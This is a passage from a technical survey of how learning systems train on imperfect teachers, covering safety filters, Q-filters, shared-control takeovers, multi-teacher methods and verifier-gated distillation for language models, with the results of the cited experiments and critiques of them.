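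Suppose the car is 1 m from an obstacle and γ is 0.1. The margin is 1 − 0.42² ≈ 0.824, so the next margin must be at least 0.741. Moving to 0.96 m passes, but moving to 0.94 m fails, even though that is still more than twice the 0.42 m minimum distance. The score therefore detects that a car is approaching too fast before the car gets too close. If γ were 1, only the distance after the step would matter.

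When the score becomes negative, the filter ends the run. It also deletes the preceding 70 steps, because the mistake probably happened before the danger appeared. The right number of steps to delete depends on how strict the filter should be. Sun and colleagues describe the score as a heuristic and do not require h to meet the conditions that would guarantee safety in a controller.

The published formula for h has a minus sign between the two squared distances, both in the revised paper and in the first version by Sun, Yang and Mangharam (2023). This can't be the intended safety margin, because a car 5 m from an obstacle along the y-axis would have a margin of about −25, while one 5 m away along the x-axis would have about +25. The usual formula for a circular obstacle has a plus sign, as in the safe-control paper *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026). The minus is therefore probably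 a misprint, but the results depend on the sign used in the experiment's code.

### Choosing between conflicting teachers

A demonstration that passes the safety test can still conflict with another teacher's labels. After each run, MEGA-DAgger compares the new observations with those in the dataset. Each observation is a lidar scan, a list of distances to the surrounding surfaces. MEGA-DAgger compares scans by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the distances in both have the same proportions and lower otherwise. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two situations as the same.

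Within each group of similar situations, the system scores every label for safety and for speed, rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, and adds them. The label with the highest total replaces all the others in the group. If one label scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for speed, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7, the second wins by 1.3 to 1.1. It would still win if nine teachers had given the first label and only one had given the second. Choosing a single label avoids averaging a left turn with a right turn, but one misleading score can cause a bad label to replace many good ones.

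If the similarity threshold is 1, the system never replaces a label, and if the threshold is too low, the system copies labels between situations that call for different actions. Sun and colleagues found that 0.95 worked best. The first version of the paper lists 0.99 but reports the same collision and overtaking rates, so it is unclear which setting produced them.

### MEGA-DAgger's racing experiments

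Sun and colleagues tested MEGA-DAgger in a simulator for one-tenth-scale racing cars, where the student had to overtake an opponent. They created flawed teachers by taking a program that had won a racing competition and reversing its steering with a chosen probability. The unmodified program drove the opponent's car.

The first experiment used one teacher and the safety filter, without the step that resolves conflicts. The error probability ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, and each student trained over 1,000 runs. A second student trained with HG-DAgger, with labels removed at random until its dataset matched the filtered one in size. This control separates the effect of removing dangerous labels from the effect of having less data.

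| Error probability | Labels removed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 82% |

The filtered student overtook more often and collided less often than the control, though both got worse as the teacher made more errors. Even with an error probability of 1.0, the filtered student overtook in about 30% of test runs. Reversed steering sometimes took the car safely past the opponent on the other side, and the filter kept those stretches. Because the filter selects actions by where they lead, it can keep an action that the experimenters intended as a mistake.

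The control shows only that, for a dataset of a given size, removing dangerous stretches is better than removing labels at random. It does not show whether filtering is better than keeping all the labels. At the highest error probability, a student trained on all of them would have had more than five times as much data.

The second experiment used five teachers, each with an error probability of 0.5 and a different random seed. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment five times and compared the final MEGA-DAgger student with its teachers.

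| Driver | Collisions | Overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| MEGA-DAgger student | 21.2% | 78.1% |
| Teacher 1 | 34.0% | 65.7% |
| Teacher 2 | 40.1% | 59.4% |
| Teacher 3 | 29.1% | 70.6% |
| Teacher 4 | 39.2% | 60.5% |
| Teacher 5 | 31.7% | 68.1% |
| Average of the teachers | 34.8% | 64.9% |

The student beat even the best teacher, by 7.9 percentage points on collisions and 7.5 on overtakes. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the teachers having different weaknesses. They plotted the collisions on one track and found that the teachers tended to crash in different places, so where one teacher crashed, another could often supply a better label.

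They also report an average improvement of about 45% over HG-DAgger, and about 15% over HG-DAgger with the safety filter. But the HG-DAgger students learned from only one teacher, so the experiment can't show how much of the 15% came from resolving conflicts and how much from having five teachers.

Performance peaked after about 300 training runs and then declined. Sun and colleagues suggest that bad labels kept getting through the filter and accumulated in the dataset. This would fit DAgger's practice of never removing old labels, but they did not test the explanation. The decline makes it more important to choose the best student from all the rounds, which is DAgger's final step.

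The experimental conditions also favour the method in some ways. All five teachers came from the same program, and the experimenters controlled the random process that produced their errors. Human drivers may share a bad habit, in which case no teacher supplies a better label. Collisions in a race are easy to define and quick to appear, whereas a robot's poor grip on an object may cause trouble much later. The evidence comes from two tracks in one simulator. Sun and colleagues later showed a trained student overtaking on a real small-scale car, but they did not report how often it succeeded.

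### When every demonstration succeeds

A success filter removes nothing if all the teacher's demonstrations succeed, but they can still be poor examples for the student. A person may be able to lift a spoon by the edge of its bowl, while a robot that copies the grip often drops it. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Demo-SCORE, which uses the student's attempts to judge the teacher's demonstrations.

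Demo-SCORE works as follows.

1. A first student trains on all the demonstrations.
2. The researchers save several versions of it during training, run each one on the task, and record which runs succeed.
3. A small neural network, the classifier, learns to predict from the robot's state at one moment whether the run will succeed. The researchers train a separate classifier on the runs of each saved version except the last, and keep the one that best predicts the last version's results.
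4. The chosen classifier scores every state in each original demonstration, and the filter averages those scores.
5. The filter keeps a demonstration if its average exceeds the classifier's average prediction for the student runs it trained on.
6. A new student trains on the remaining demonstrations, or the first student continues training on them.

The student acts alone in the test runs, so the method doesn't need to divide credit between student and teacher. It measures whether this student can reliably use the teacher's strategy. Unlike DAgger, it collects no new labels from the teacher.

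In a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, Chen and colleagues mixed demonstrations from a skilled person with successful runs by scripted controllers. They tried six mixtures, and the filter removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations. On average, the new students succeeded in 94.4% of test runs, compared with 79.9% for students trained on everything. Adding the student's own successful runs while keeping all the demonstrations gave 88.2%, but left the unreliable strategies in the dataset.

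The results were similar on a real two-armed robot. In 30 test runs on each of four tasks, filtering raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points, almost 30 on average. When the task was to pick up a strawberry, Demo-SCORE tended to remove demonstrations that approached the strawberry from above and keep those that approached from the side. With a marker pen, it removed demonstrations in which the robot held the edge of the cap. Chen and colleagues note that people might not have recognised these demonstrations as unreliable.

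Demo-SCORE needs fairly few test runs. The average success rate in the peg task was still 92.0% when the classifiers were trained on only ten runs from each saved version of the student. Choosing the classifier by its predictions for a different version of the student mattered more. Without that check, the rate fell to 88.5%, because the classifier learned details of one student's runs that did not apply to the demonstrations.

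The main version of Demo-SCORE accepts or rejects whole demonstrations, so it can miss a short bad stretch. If 90 states score 0.8 and ten score 0.1, the average is 0.73, which may be high enough to pass. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that removes individual segments. It reached 93.4% in the peg task, about the same as the main version, because the demonstrations there differed mainly in overall strategy. Segment filtering could matter more in a long task, where one demonstration may contain both useful and unreliable parts.

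The method fails if the first student never succeeds, since the classifier then has no successful runs to learn from. Giving runs partial credit can help in that case. In a five-part task that involved filling a cup with jellybeans, the first student never completed the whole sequence. Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on the share of parts each run completed, and the student trained on the filtered demonstrations finished the whole task in 20% of runs.

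A low score may also mean that the student had too few examples to learn from. If a good strategy appears in only 20 of 220 demonstrations, the first student may perform it badly, and the filter may then remove those few examples when adding more might have been better. Some failures also depend on the robot's equipment. In a simulated two-arm task, certain grasps sometimes blocked the overhead camera's view of the parts the robot had to join. A student with a second camera might learn those grasps easily, so a demonstration that is unsuitable for one student may still help another.

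## Can a filter compare the teacher's action with the student's own?

A filter with a fixed standard does not adjust as the student improves. If it accepts only teachers who succeed at least 70% of the time, it will accept one with an 80% success rate even when the student already succeeds 90% of the time and may get worse by copying. It will also reject a teacher with a 40% success rate, from whom a beginner who succeeds 10% of the time could learn a lot. The same teacher may also be better than the student on bends and worse on straights, which overall success rates do not show.

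A relative test compares the action the teacher recommends with the one the student would have taken in the same situation. The student follows the label only if the teacher's action is likely to lead to a higher return. Early in training, most labels should pass. As the student improves, the test should reject more of them, without anyone having to adjust a threshold.

### The Q-filter

The comparison uses an action-value function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and then following a particular policy to the end of the task. V(s) is the expected return when the policy chooses the first action too. In practice, a neural network called a critic estimates Q from the rewards that follow each action. The filter therefore needs rewards, which standard DAgger does not.

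Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, introduced the Q-filter for students that learn from rewards and demonstrations at the same time. Their cloning loss is

L = Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² × 1[Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))]

where aᵢ is the teacher's action in situation sᵢ and π(sᵢ) is the student's. The squared distance pulls the student towards the teacher's action. The last factor is 1 if the critic gives the teacher's action the higher value, and 0 otherwise. Both values assume that the student acts from the next step on. A label that fails the test drops out of the cloning loss, but the recorded action and its reward still help to train the critic.

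The token-by-token reward in on-policy distillation looks similar, but it measures what the teacher prefers, while Q estimates what will happen.

Nair and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of several simulated robot-arm tasks. In one task, the arm had to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach. Only 7 of the demonstrations succeeded, so a success filter would have removed the other 93. A student trained with the Q-filter still learned the task about twice as fast as one without demonstrations. In a harder task, stacking three blocks, the full method reached a 99% success rate, versus 1% for cloning alone.

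Most of that gain came from combining demonstrations with rewards. To test the filter's own effect, Nair and colleagues also trained students that copied every label, and these students took longer to learn to stack three blocks. Results were mixed for taller towers. The researchers suggest that students relied less on the demonstrations in those tasks because they received a reward for each block placed. They repeated the runs with four and five blocks only twice, so there is little evidence for or against the filter on longer tasks.

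### When the value estimate is wrong

Suppose a car is approaching a bend. The student's steering would lead to a return of 70 and the teacher's to 60, so the filter should reject the teacher's label. But the critic has trained on many examples of the student's action and few of the teacher's, and it estimates returns of 68 for the student's and 71 for the teacher's. The filter therefore accepts the label, and the cloning loss trains the student towards an action that lowers the return by 10. The lower returns will gradually correct the critic if the student then carries out that action, but the error can persist if nobody does, as is common in DAgger.

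Errors in the estimated values are most likely to make the filter choose wrongly when the two actions are nearly equal in value. If both estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the filter makes the wrong choice 24% of the time when the true difference is 10 points, and 47% of the time when it is 1 point. Small differences are typical of robots that choose many actions a second, because a single action hardly changes the return. Each wrong choice then lowers the return only slightly, but the filter does little better than chance.

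Bøhn, Moe and Johansen identified this problem and a second one in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance* (2019). The student is trained to choose the action the critic rates highest, so it soon finds actions that the critic overrates. The filter then rejects good labels because the student's own choices look better than they are. In their experiments, the original Q-filter accepted few labels at the start, when the student most needed help, and later settled at accepting about 30–50% of them, however good the teacher was.

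An untrained critic can damage the student's policy even without a filter. Nair and colleagues cloned the demonstrations first and then switched to reinforcement learning. The critic was still untrained at the switch, and its guidance destroyed the cloned policy in the first round of training. Training the critic on recorded data beforehand did not solve the problem, because that data did not include the student's own behaviour.

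*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) softens the test by adding a margin, so the filter rejects a label only if the student's action looks clearly better. With a margin of 10% and a value of 50 for the student's action, the teacher's label passes if its value is above 45. This protects good labels from small errors in the critic, but also admits some labels that are slightly worse than the student's own action.

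Another difficulty is that the filter is either on or off. *SCAPE* (2021), which used a Q-filter to train robots on artificially altered demonstrations, warns that this switching tends to make training oscillate and can stop the student from settling on a policy. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) found that the filter did worse in every test than reducing the weight of all the teacher's labels over time. The paper suggests that the abrupt switching and the critic's early mistakes caused this.

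### A separate value function for the teacher

Bøhn and colleagues kept the filter but changed how it values the teacher's action. Their teachers were hand-written controllers that could label any situation during training, as in DAgger. Before training the student, they fitted a separate function, Q_teacher, to data from the controller's own runs, and then left it unchanged. A label passes if

Q_teacher(s, teacher's action) > Q_student(s, student's action)

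The estimated value of the teacher's action is fairly reliable from the start. The student's critic begins as a copy of Q_teacher, so their scales are comparable.

The experiments covered three simulated robot-arm tasks, with five repetitions each. The teacher controller for picking up and placing a block reached every goal in the test set, while the one for sliding a puck reached only 21%. The new filter accepted most labels from the pick-and-place controller and fewer from the weaker ones, and it accepted fewer as the student improved. In the pick-and-place task, students succeeded considerably more often with the new filter than with the original Q-filter. In the sliding and pushing tasks, the two filters gave about the same final results. The improvement therefore came from no longer rejecting a good teacher's labels, and the experiments give little evidence that the new filter was better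 at rejecting bad ones.

Further tests suggest that the comparison itself was responsible. Giving the original filter the same pretrained critic made little difference. Without the cloning loss, the new method performed about as well as a student with no teacher. A simple schedule that reduced the weight of all labels to zero over the first 500,000 steps often produced the fastest early learning, but it worked in only one of five repetitions of the sliding task, where the teacher was weakest.

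The new filter also has a weakness that Bøhn and colleagues acknowledge. After the first action, the teacher finishes the task on the left side of the comparison, and the student finishes it on the right. The teacher's action may therefore pass because the teacher would handle the rest of the task more successfully, even if the action itself is no better than the student's.

### Letting the student disagree with a weak teacher

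The same comparison can determine whether the teacher or the student controls the system. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), in which a teacher can take over from a student during training. In earlier systems of this kind, the teacher took over whenever the student's action differed too much from its own, so a student could never practise overtaking a slow car if its cautious teacher preferred to follow it.

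In TS2C, the teacher takes over only if

V_teacher(s) − E[Q_teacher(s, student's action)] > ε

where E averages over the actions the student might choose and ε is a tolerance. Both values assume that the teacher acts from the next step on. AdapMen uses much the same rule to decide when to collect labels, but then copies them. The TS2C student never copies the teacher directly. It learns by reinforcement learning from everything that happens, whoever is in control, with a penalty for the step just before a takeover.

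The rule guarantees a minimum return for the teacher and student acting together:

R(shared control) ≥ R(teacher) − ε / (1 − γ)

R is the expected return and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. The lower limit holds because each action the rule allows loses at most ε compared with the teacher, and the discounted number of steps is 1 / (1 − γ). The paper also gives a slightly tighter version, with the loss reduced according to how often the teacher intervenes. There is no upper limit, so the student may do much better than the teacher. When the teacher takes over based on differences in action, the paper derives both lower and upper limits, and the possible loss grows with 1 / (1 − γ)².

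The guarantee is loose in practice. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99 and tolerance of 1.2, it allows a loss of 120, six times the bonus for reaching the destination. It also covers only shared control during training, not the student driving alone afterwards.

A critic trained on the teacher's runs may be unreliable in situations that only the student reaches. Xue and colleagues therefore let the teacher drive for the first 50,000 steps, adding random noise to its actions to reach more varied situations, and trained ten critics on the resulting data. The teacher takes over if the critics' average estimate shows too large a loss from the student's action, or if their estimates for that action vary too much. Disagreement between critics is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the teacher would act well in the unfamiliar situation. The critics also learn from the same data,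 so they may all be wrong in the same way.

Most of the experiments used a driving simulator, with 100 road scenes for training and 50 others for testing. The high-, medium- and low-performing teachers were copies of one policy saved at different stages of its training. TS2C students converged within 200,000 steps with all three teachers and ended up outperforming the weaker ones. Students trained with two earlier takeover methods did much worse with the medium and low teachers. TS2C students also crashed or left the lane less often during training, even though the teacher controlled fewer than 5% of steps.

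On three simulated control tasks, TS2C outperformed reinforcement learning without a teacher. But on the simplest task, balancing a pendulum, a method based on differences in action did best. Xue and colleagues explain that this task required only small changes to the teacher's actions, so staying close to the teacher helped. When they removed parts of TS2C, the group of critics and the penalty for takeovers both proved important, while the exact limit on disagreement made little difference.

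### Choosing among several fallible teachers

With several teachers, the student has to decide which one to compare itself with. MEGA-DAgger picks the label with the best immediate scores for safety and speed. An algorithm called MAMBA uses the expected return for the rest of the task. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, define its baseline as the value of the best teacher in each situation:

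f_max(s) = maxₖ Vₖ(s)

where Vₖ(s) is the expected return if teacher k takes over in situation s and finishes the task.

Comparing teachers at each stage can reveal combinations that no single teacher would show. Suppose a delivery has two stages. Teacher A completes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5, and teacher B does the reverse. Both complete the whole delivery 45% of the time, so neither has the better overall record. After the first stage, B's value is 0.9 and A's is 0.5, so the baseline is 0.9. A student that looks one stage ahead can calculate that A's first action has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while B's has 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. It should learn the first stage from A and the second from B, and will then succeed 81% of the time.

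Looking ahead matters here because a student that followed the teacher with the higher value would have no basis for choosing at the start, and might pick B. Cheng and colleagues prove that following the best teacher in each situation and looking one step ahead both give at least as high a return as any single teacher, though neither method is always better than the other.

MAMBA has to estimate these values, which it does as follows.

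1. The student starts the task and acts until a randomly chosen moment.
2. A randomly chosen teacher takes over and finishes.
3. The return after the takeover updates the estimate of that teacher's value.
4. The student performs the whole task alone, and shifts towards actions that did better than the baseline predicted.

MAMBA evaluates the teachers from situations the student reaches. It doesn't need a record of their actions, but it does need rewards, because it has no other way to determine which teacher is better in a given situation.

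For N rounds of training, the guarantee has the form

R(best student) ≥ E[f_max(s₀)] + Δ − c − O(b + √(v/N))

The first term is the return from choosing the best single teacher for each starting situation s₀. Δ is the extra gain from looking ahead, which includes the benefit of switching teachers partway through. The term c accounts for limits on what the student can represent. The last term covers errors in the training signal, where v is the random variation and b is the systematic error. More rounds reduce the effect of random variation but not of systematic error, so a persistent mistake about a teacher's value can permanently limit the student's performance.

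Taking a maximum makes such mistakes more likely. If eight teachers all have a true value of 50 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will average about 64. For each added teacher, the system must also learn another value function from the same number of runs.

Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA with one, two, four and eight half-trained teachers on simulated control tasks. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, the best teacher scored 87 and the worst 9. Adding teachers with lower overall scores could still speed up learning, presumably because they were better in some situations. The benefit was smaller in the more complex tasks, and they attribute this to poorer value estimates. Even with one teacher, MAMBA did better than reinforcement learning alone and an earlier method that looked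 only one step ahead.

### Who finishes the task?

A teacher's action may be good only if the teacher also carries out the steps that follow. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a narrow gap or by a wider route. These are the chances of success after each first move:

| First move | Teacher finishes | Student finishes | Each finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
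| Wider route | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 |

The teacher recommends the gap and the student prefers the wider route. Bøhn and colleagues' filter would accept the label, because 0.90 is higher than 0.75, and a student that learned only this first move would fail 80% of the time. The original Q-filter would reject it, because 0.20 is lower than 0.75. But that could also be a mistake in the long run, because the gap would become the better choice if the student learned the teacher's later steps as well. A student that never enters the gap gets no practice there, so its low estimate may never change.

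In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) studied how to improve on a poor teacher. They point out that a guarantee of doing almost as well as the teacher is useless if the teacher is a poor existing system that the student is meant to replace. Their algorithm, LOLS, lets the student act up to a given step, tries every possible action there, and completes the task after each one, using the teacher with probability β and the student otherwise. The student then learns to choose the actions with the lowest final loss.

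They prove that if the teacher always finishes, an imperfect teacher can lead the student to a policy that would be far better with one decision changed. With a mixture, the averaged student satisfies

β × [J(student) − J(teacher)] + (1 − β) × Σₜ [J(student) − Jₜ*] ≤ Tδ

As in DAgger's guarantee, J is the expected loss and T is the number of steps. Jₜ* is the lowest loss the student could achieve by changing only its decision at step t, and δ is the average error in learning. The second part can't be negative, so if δ is small, the student must either do about as well as the teacher, with little to gain from any single change, or already be much better than the teacher. The result holds for any teacher, even a bad one. But reaching a policy that no single change can improve may take a number of updates that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

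Chang and colleagues tested LOLS on sentence parsing, where the student must identify which word each word depends on. They used three teachers: one that was perfect, one that chose well only in obvious cases, and one that chose arbitrary legal actions. The table gives the percentage of words that the student connected correctly. In the mixture, the teacher and the student each finished the parse half the time.

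| Teacher | Teacher finishes | Mixture | Student finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Good in obvious cases | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Letting the teacher finish worked well only when the teacher was perfect. The mixture lost little in that case and was much better with the other two teachers. The last column shouldn't depend on the teacher, so its spread of 0.7 points gives a rough idea of the variation due to chance. Even with the arbitrary teacher, the mixture's advantage over the student alone is larger than this spread. Chang and colleagues had unusually good evidence because they knew the correct parse of every training sentence and could score every attempt exactly.

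### Using the takeover and ignoring the action

Many tasks have no reward function, but a person can often see that something is going wrong. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has not shown the car how to drive well, since it would be better to avoid the situation, but the fact that the driver intervened is still useful information.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) derives a reward from the teacher's interventions. The step just before an intervention receives −1 and every other step receives 0. The student uses reinforcement learning to avoid interventions. The training data includes the teacher's actions as a record of what happened, but no loss trains the student to imitate them.

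In simulation, Luo and colleagues used teachers of different quality. A teacher was likely to intervene when a reference value function gave the teacher's action a clearly higher value than the student's, so the teacher in effect compared the two actions. The table gives average scores for the strongest and weakest teachers. The score for the pen task is a success rate, and for the other tasks 100 is a reference expert's level.

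| Task | Teacher | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Two-legged walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

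With weak teachers, the difference is very large. RLIF's score hardly depended on how well the teacher walked or hopped. It was not the highest in every comparison in the paper, since a version of HG-DAgger with random interventions scored 113 with the strongest walking teacher.

These teachers were weak at acting but very good at judging. In the walking task, the reference value function was based on data from an expert at the 110 level. When Luo and colleagues based it on an expert at the 60 level instead, the student of the weakest teacher scored 67 rather than 103. With an expert at the 10 level, the student scored 34, which was still better than its teacher. The drop shows that RLIF depends on someone knowing when to step in. All the students also started with some recorded demonstrations from a good expert, so they were not learning from the weak teacher alone.

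The paper's theoretical result does not explain such large gains. It assumes that the teacher's own behaviour would not trigger interventions, and its proof shows that the student's return is close to both the teacher's return and the return of the policy used for judging. A teacher that walks badly but judges well doesn't fit those assumptions unless the permitted error is large.

Human supervisors may be closer to the favourable case, because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Luo and colleagues had a person supervise a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the robot fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test runs. On another task, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of test runs after seven rounds.

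### Matching the teacher's value instead of its actions

A student can also use values without trying to beat the teacher. The difference in return between them can be written as a sum over the student's own run:

R(teacher) − R(student) = Σₜ E[Q_teacher(sₜ, teacher's action) − Q_teacher(sₜ, student's action)]

Each term compares the student's action with the teacher's, with the teacher finishing the task after either one. If a teacher passes obstacles on the left or the right with equal success, a student that always goes left will disagree with many labels, but every term will be zero. DAgger would still treat those disagreements as errors.

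*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in an algorithm called OVI. OVI observes the teacher's actions in situations the student reaches, but no rewards, so it can't estimate Q_teacher directly. Instead, it starts with a set of candidate value functions and assumes the true one is among them. It repeatedly finds the candidate that gives the teacher's actions the largest advantage over the student's, then shifts the student towards actions to which this candidate assigns high values. Once no candidate gives a large advantage, the true one can't either, so the student's return must be close to the teacher's.

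Matching values can require a much simpler student model than matching actions, because the student doesn't have to reproduce choices that make no difference to the return. The number of labels OVI needs depends on the size of the set of value functions, not on the complexity of the teacher's policy. In the general guarantee, this number grows roughly with the fifth power of the task's length.

The method also depends on asking the teacher about situations the student reaches. Viano and colleagues prove that with recorded demonstrations alone, the amount of data needed can grow with the number of possible situations, even in a two-step task with only two candidate value functions. Knowing the reward function is not enough either, even if the student can question the teacher, because the function identifies the rewarding situations but not the actions that lead to them.

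In experiments on four standard control tasks, the teacher was a network with 64 neurons in each of two hidden layers, and the students had between 2 and 64 per layer. DAgger and cloning both did well with full-size students but worse as the students became smaller, while a simplified version of OVI still did well at the smallest size. In an artificial task with many equally good policies, OVI reached the teacher's return much faster than DAgger, although its behaviour did not become any more like the teacher's.

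OVI addresses a different problem from the Q-filter, because its target is still the teacher's return. It is designed to match the values of the teacher's own policy, and it provides no independent evidence that a label is bad. If the teacher succeeds only 40% of the time, the guarantee of Viano and colleagues is that the student will succeed about as often.

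## How is a language-model teacher tested before its student learns from it?

A language model's work is often easy to check, because a mathematics problem has a known answer and a computer can run a program to test it. A filter can therefore test the teacher on the same problem the student is about to learn from, without a critic to estimate the value of every action. But the teacher's finished answer is only indirect evidence about the quality of its labels, because each label concerns a single token in text that the student wrote.

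### Teacher-Gated On-Policy Distillation

*Verify Before You Distill*, published in August 2026, presents Teacher-Gated On-Policy Distillation (TGOPD). Each prompt goes through these steps:

1. The student writes four answers.
2. Meanwhile, the teacher writes three answers of its own to the same prompt.
3. A verifier marks all seven answers right or wrong.
4. The teacher calculates the probability it would have given to each token in the student's answers.
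5. If at least two of the teacher's three answers are right, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Otherwise, it learns only from the verifier's marks on its own answers.

The teacher's three answers serve only as a test, and the student never trains on them.

Suppose the teacher gets two answers right, so the gate opens. Each token in the student's answers then receives an *advantage*, which is the usual distillation reward: the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, all multiplied by a constant β. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With β = 1, a token has an advantage of −2.3 if the student gave it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, and +1.1 if the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6. The verifier's marks on the student's answers don't affect the advantage, so training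 can penalise a token in a correct answer.

Now suppose the teacher gets only one answer right. The student falls back on *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer i is its mark, rᵢ, minus the average mark of the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

If one of the student's four answers is right, the average mark is 0.25. The right answer then has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so even the correct steps in a wrong answer get −0.25. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the marks, which would give 1.73 and −0.58, but TGOPD does not.

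If the student's answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that prompt. This was uncommon in the mathematics runs. Among prompts where the teacher failed the test, the smaller student gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 79.0%, and the larger student on 84.7%.

Three answers give only a rough estimate of the teacher's ability. If the teacher's true chance of solving a problem is R, it passes the test with probability 3R² − 2R³. A teacher with an 80% chance passes about 90% of the time, and one with a 40% chance still passes about 35% of the time. The teacher writes new answers whenever a prompt comes up again, so the decision can change.

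The test adds little time to training because it uses the teacher's processors, which would otherwise be idle for most of the run. Reading a finished answer and calculating its probabilities takes far less time than writing one. In one run, the test raised the use of the teacher's processors from 9.8% to 78.9%. In a matched comparison on code, each training step took 5.9% longer with the test.

### Does the gate help?

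The experiments used students with 4 and 35 billion parameters and covered mathematics, code and instruction following. For each subject, the researchers trained a teacher from the student's own base model with GRPO. The teacher was therefore no larger than the student, and its only advantage was its specialist training. A separate student learned each subject, so the averages in the table combine three students' results on seven benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, which tests programming.

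| Model | Average, 4B | Average, 35B | LiveCodeBench, 4B | LiveCodeBench, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.91 | 58.74 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| Teachers | 57.59 | 64.94 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| Distillation without a gate | 54.57 | 62.44 | 45.0 | 60.2 |
| TrOPD | 56.51 | 62.66 | 47.8 | 57.8 |
| RG-OPD | 56.29 | 62.06 | 45.6 | 57.0 |
| TGOPD | 56.67 | 63.53 | 47.1 | 64.0 |

The gate raised the average by 2.10 points for the smaller student and 1.09 for the larger. It raised scores in each of the three subjects for both students. If the gate had no effect, scores would rise in all six comparisons only about once in 64 times.

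The comparison with the best rival is much less certain. TrOPD, which changes the loss for tokens on which teacher and student disagree strongly, was only 0.16 points behind TGOPD at the smaller size and 0.87 at the larger. The paper reports no repeated training runs. Its scores average up to 64 answers per problem, but these all come from the same trained student, so they do not show how much a second training run would differ. Each AIME benchmark, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems. A student that goes from never solving one of these problems to always solving it gains about 0.48 points on the seven-benchmark average, which is three times TGOPD's smaller lead.

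On LiveCodeBench, the larger student scored 64.0, 1.3 points more than its teacher, while distillation without a gate barely improved on the base model. The fallback may explain this, because it lets the student learn from verified results on problems the teacher tends to get wrong. But the smaller student scored 6.2 points below its teacher on the same benchmark, so the gate does not reliably produce students that outperform their teachers.

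The gate also improved results when a single student learned all three subjects and the system sent each prompt to the relevant specialist. The average rose from 53.40 to 54.54 for the smaller student and from 60.99 to 61.94 for the larger.

TGOPD tests only the teacher's own solutions, but the student's attempt may take a different approach. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) presents RG-OPD, which decides separately for each of the student's answers whether to keep the teacher's labels. It keeps them only if the teacher and the verifier agree on whether to favor the answer. For example, it drops the labels for a correct answer if the teacher assigns that answer a lower probability than the student does. The paper reports better students than with ordinary distillation. In the comparison above, RG-OPD also beat ordinary distillation with the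 smaller student but did slightly worse with the larger one.

### A teacher that only has to beat the student

The Q-filter compares teacher and student one action at a time. With a verifier, a filter can compare them on a whole problem by counting each one's correct answers. If the teacher gets three of eight attempts right and the student gets one, this relative test accepts the teacher, while a fixed threshold of two thirds rejects it. If the teacher gets six right and the student gets seven, the relative test rejects the teacher and the threshold accepts it.

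Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, use a relative test to recover skills that a model lost during training. They trained language models with GRPO to work as agents, for example by searching Wikipedia to answer questions, and saved copies of each model along the way. In one run, the final copy solved 2,808 validation tasks, but 4,553 tasks could each be solved by at least three of the 100 saved copies. The student starts as the best copy, and all the saved copies are possible teachers.

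The method works as follows.

1. At regular intervals, the system chooses the copy that solves the most validation problems the student currently fails. Problems that remain unsolved gradually count for more in this choice.
2. The student and the chosen teacher each make the same number of attempts at a training problem. The system keeps the problem only if the teacher succeeds more often.
3. From the remaining problems, the system keeps only the student's failed attempts.
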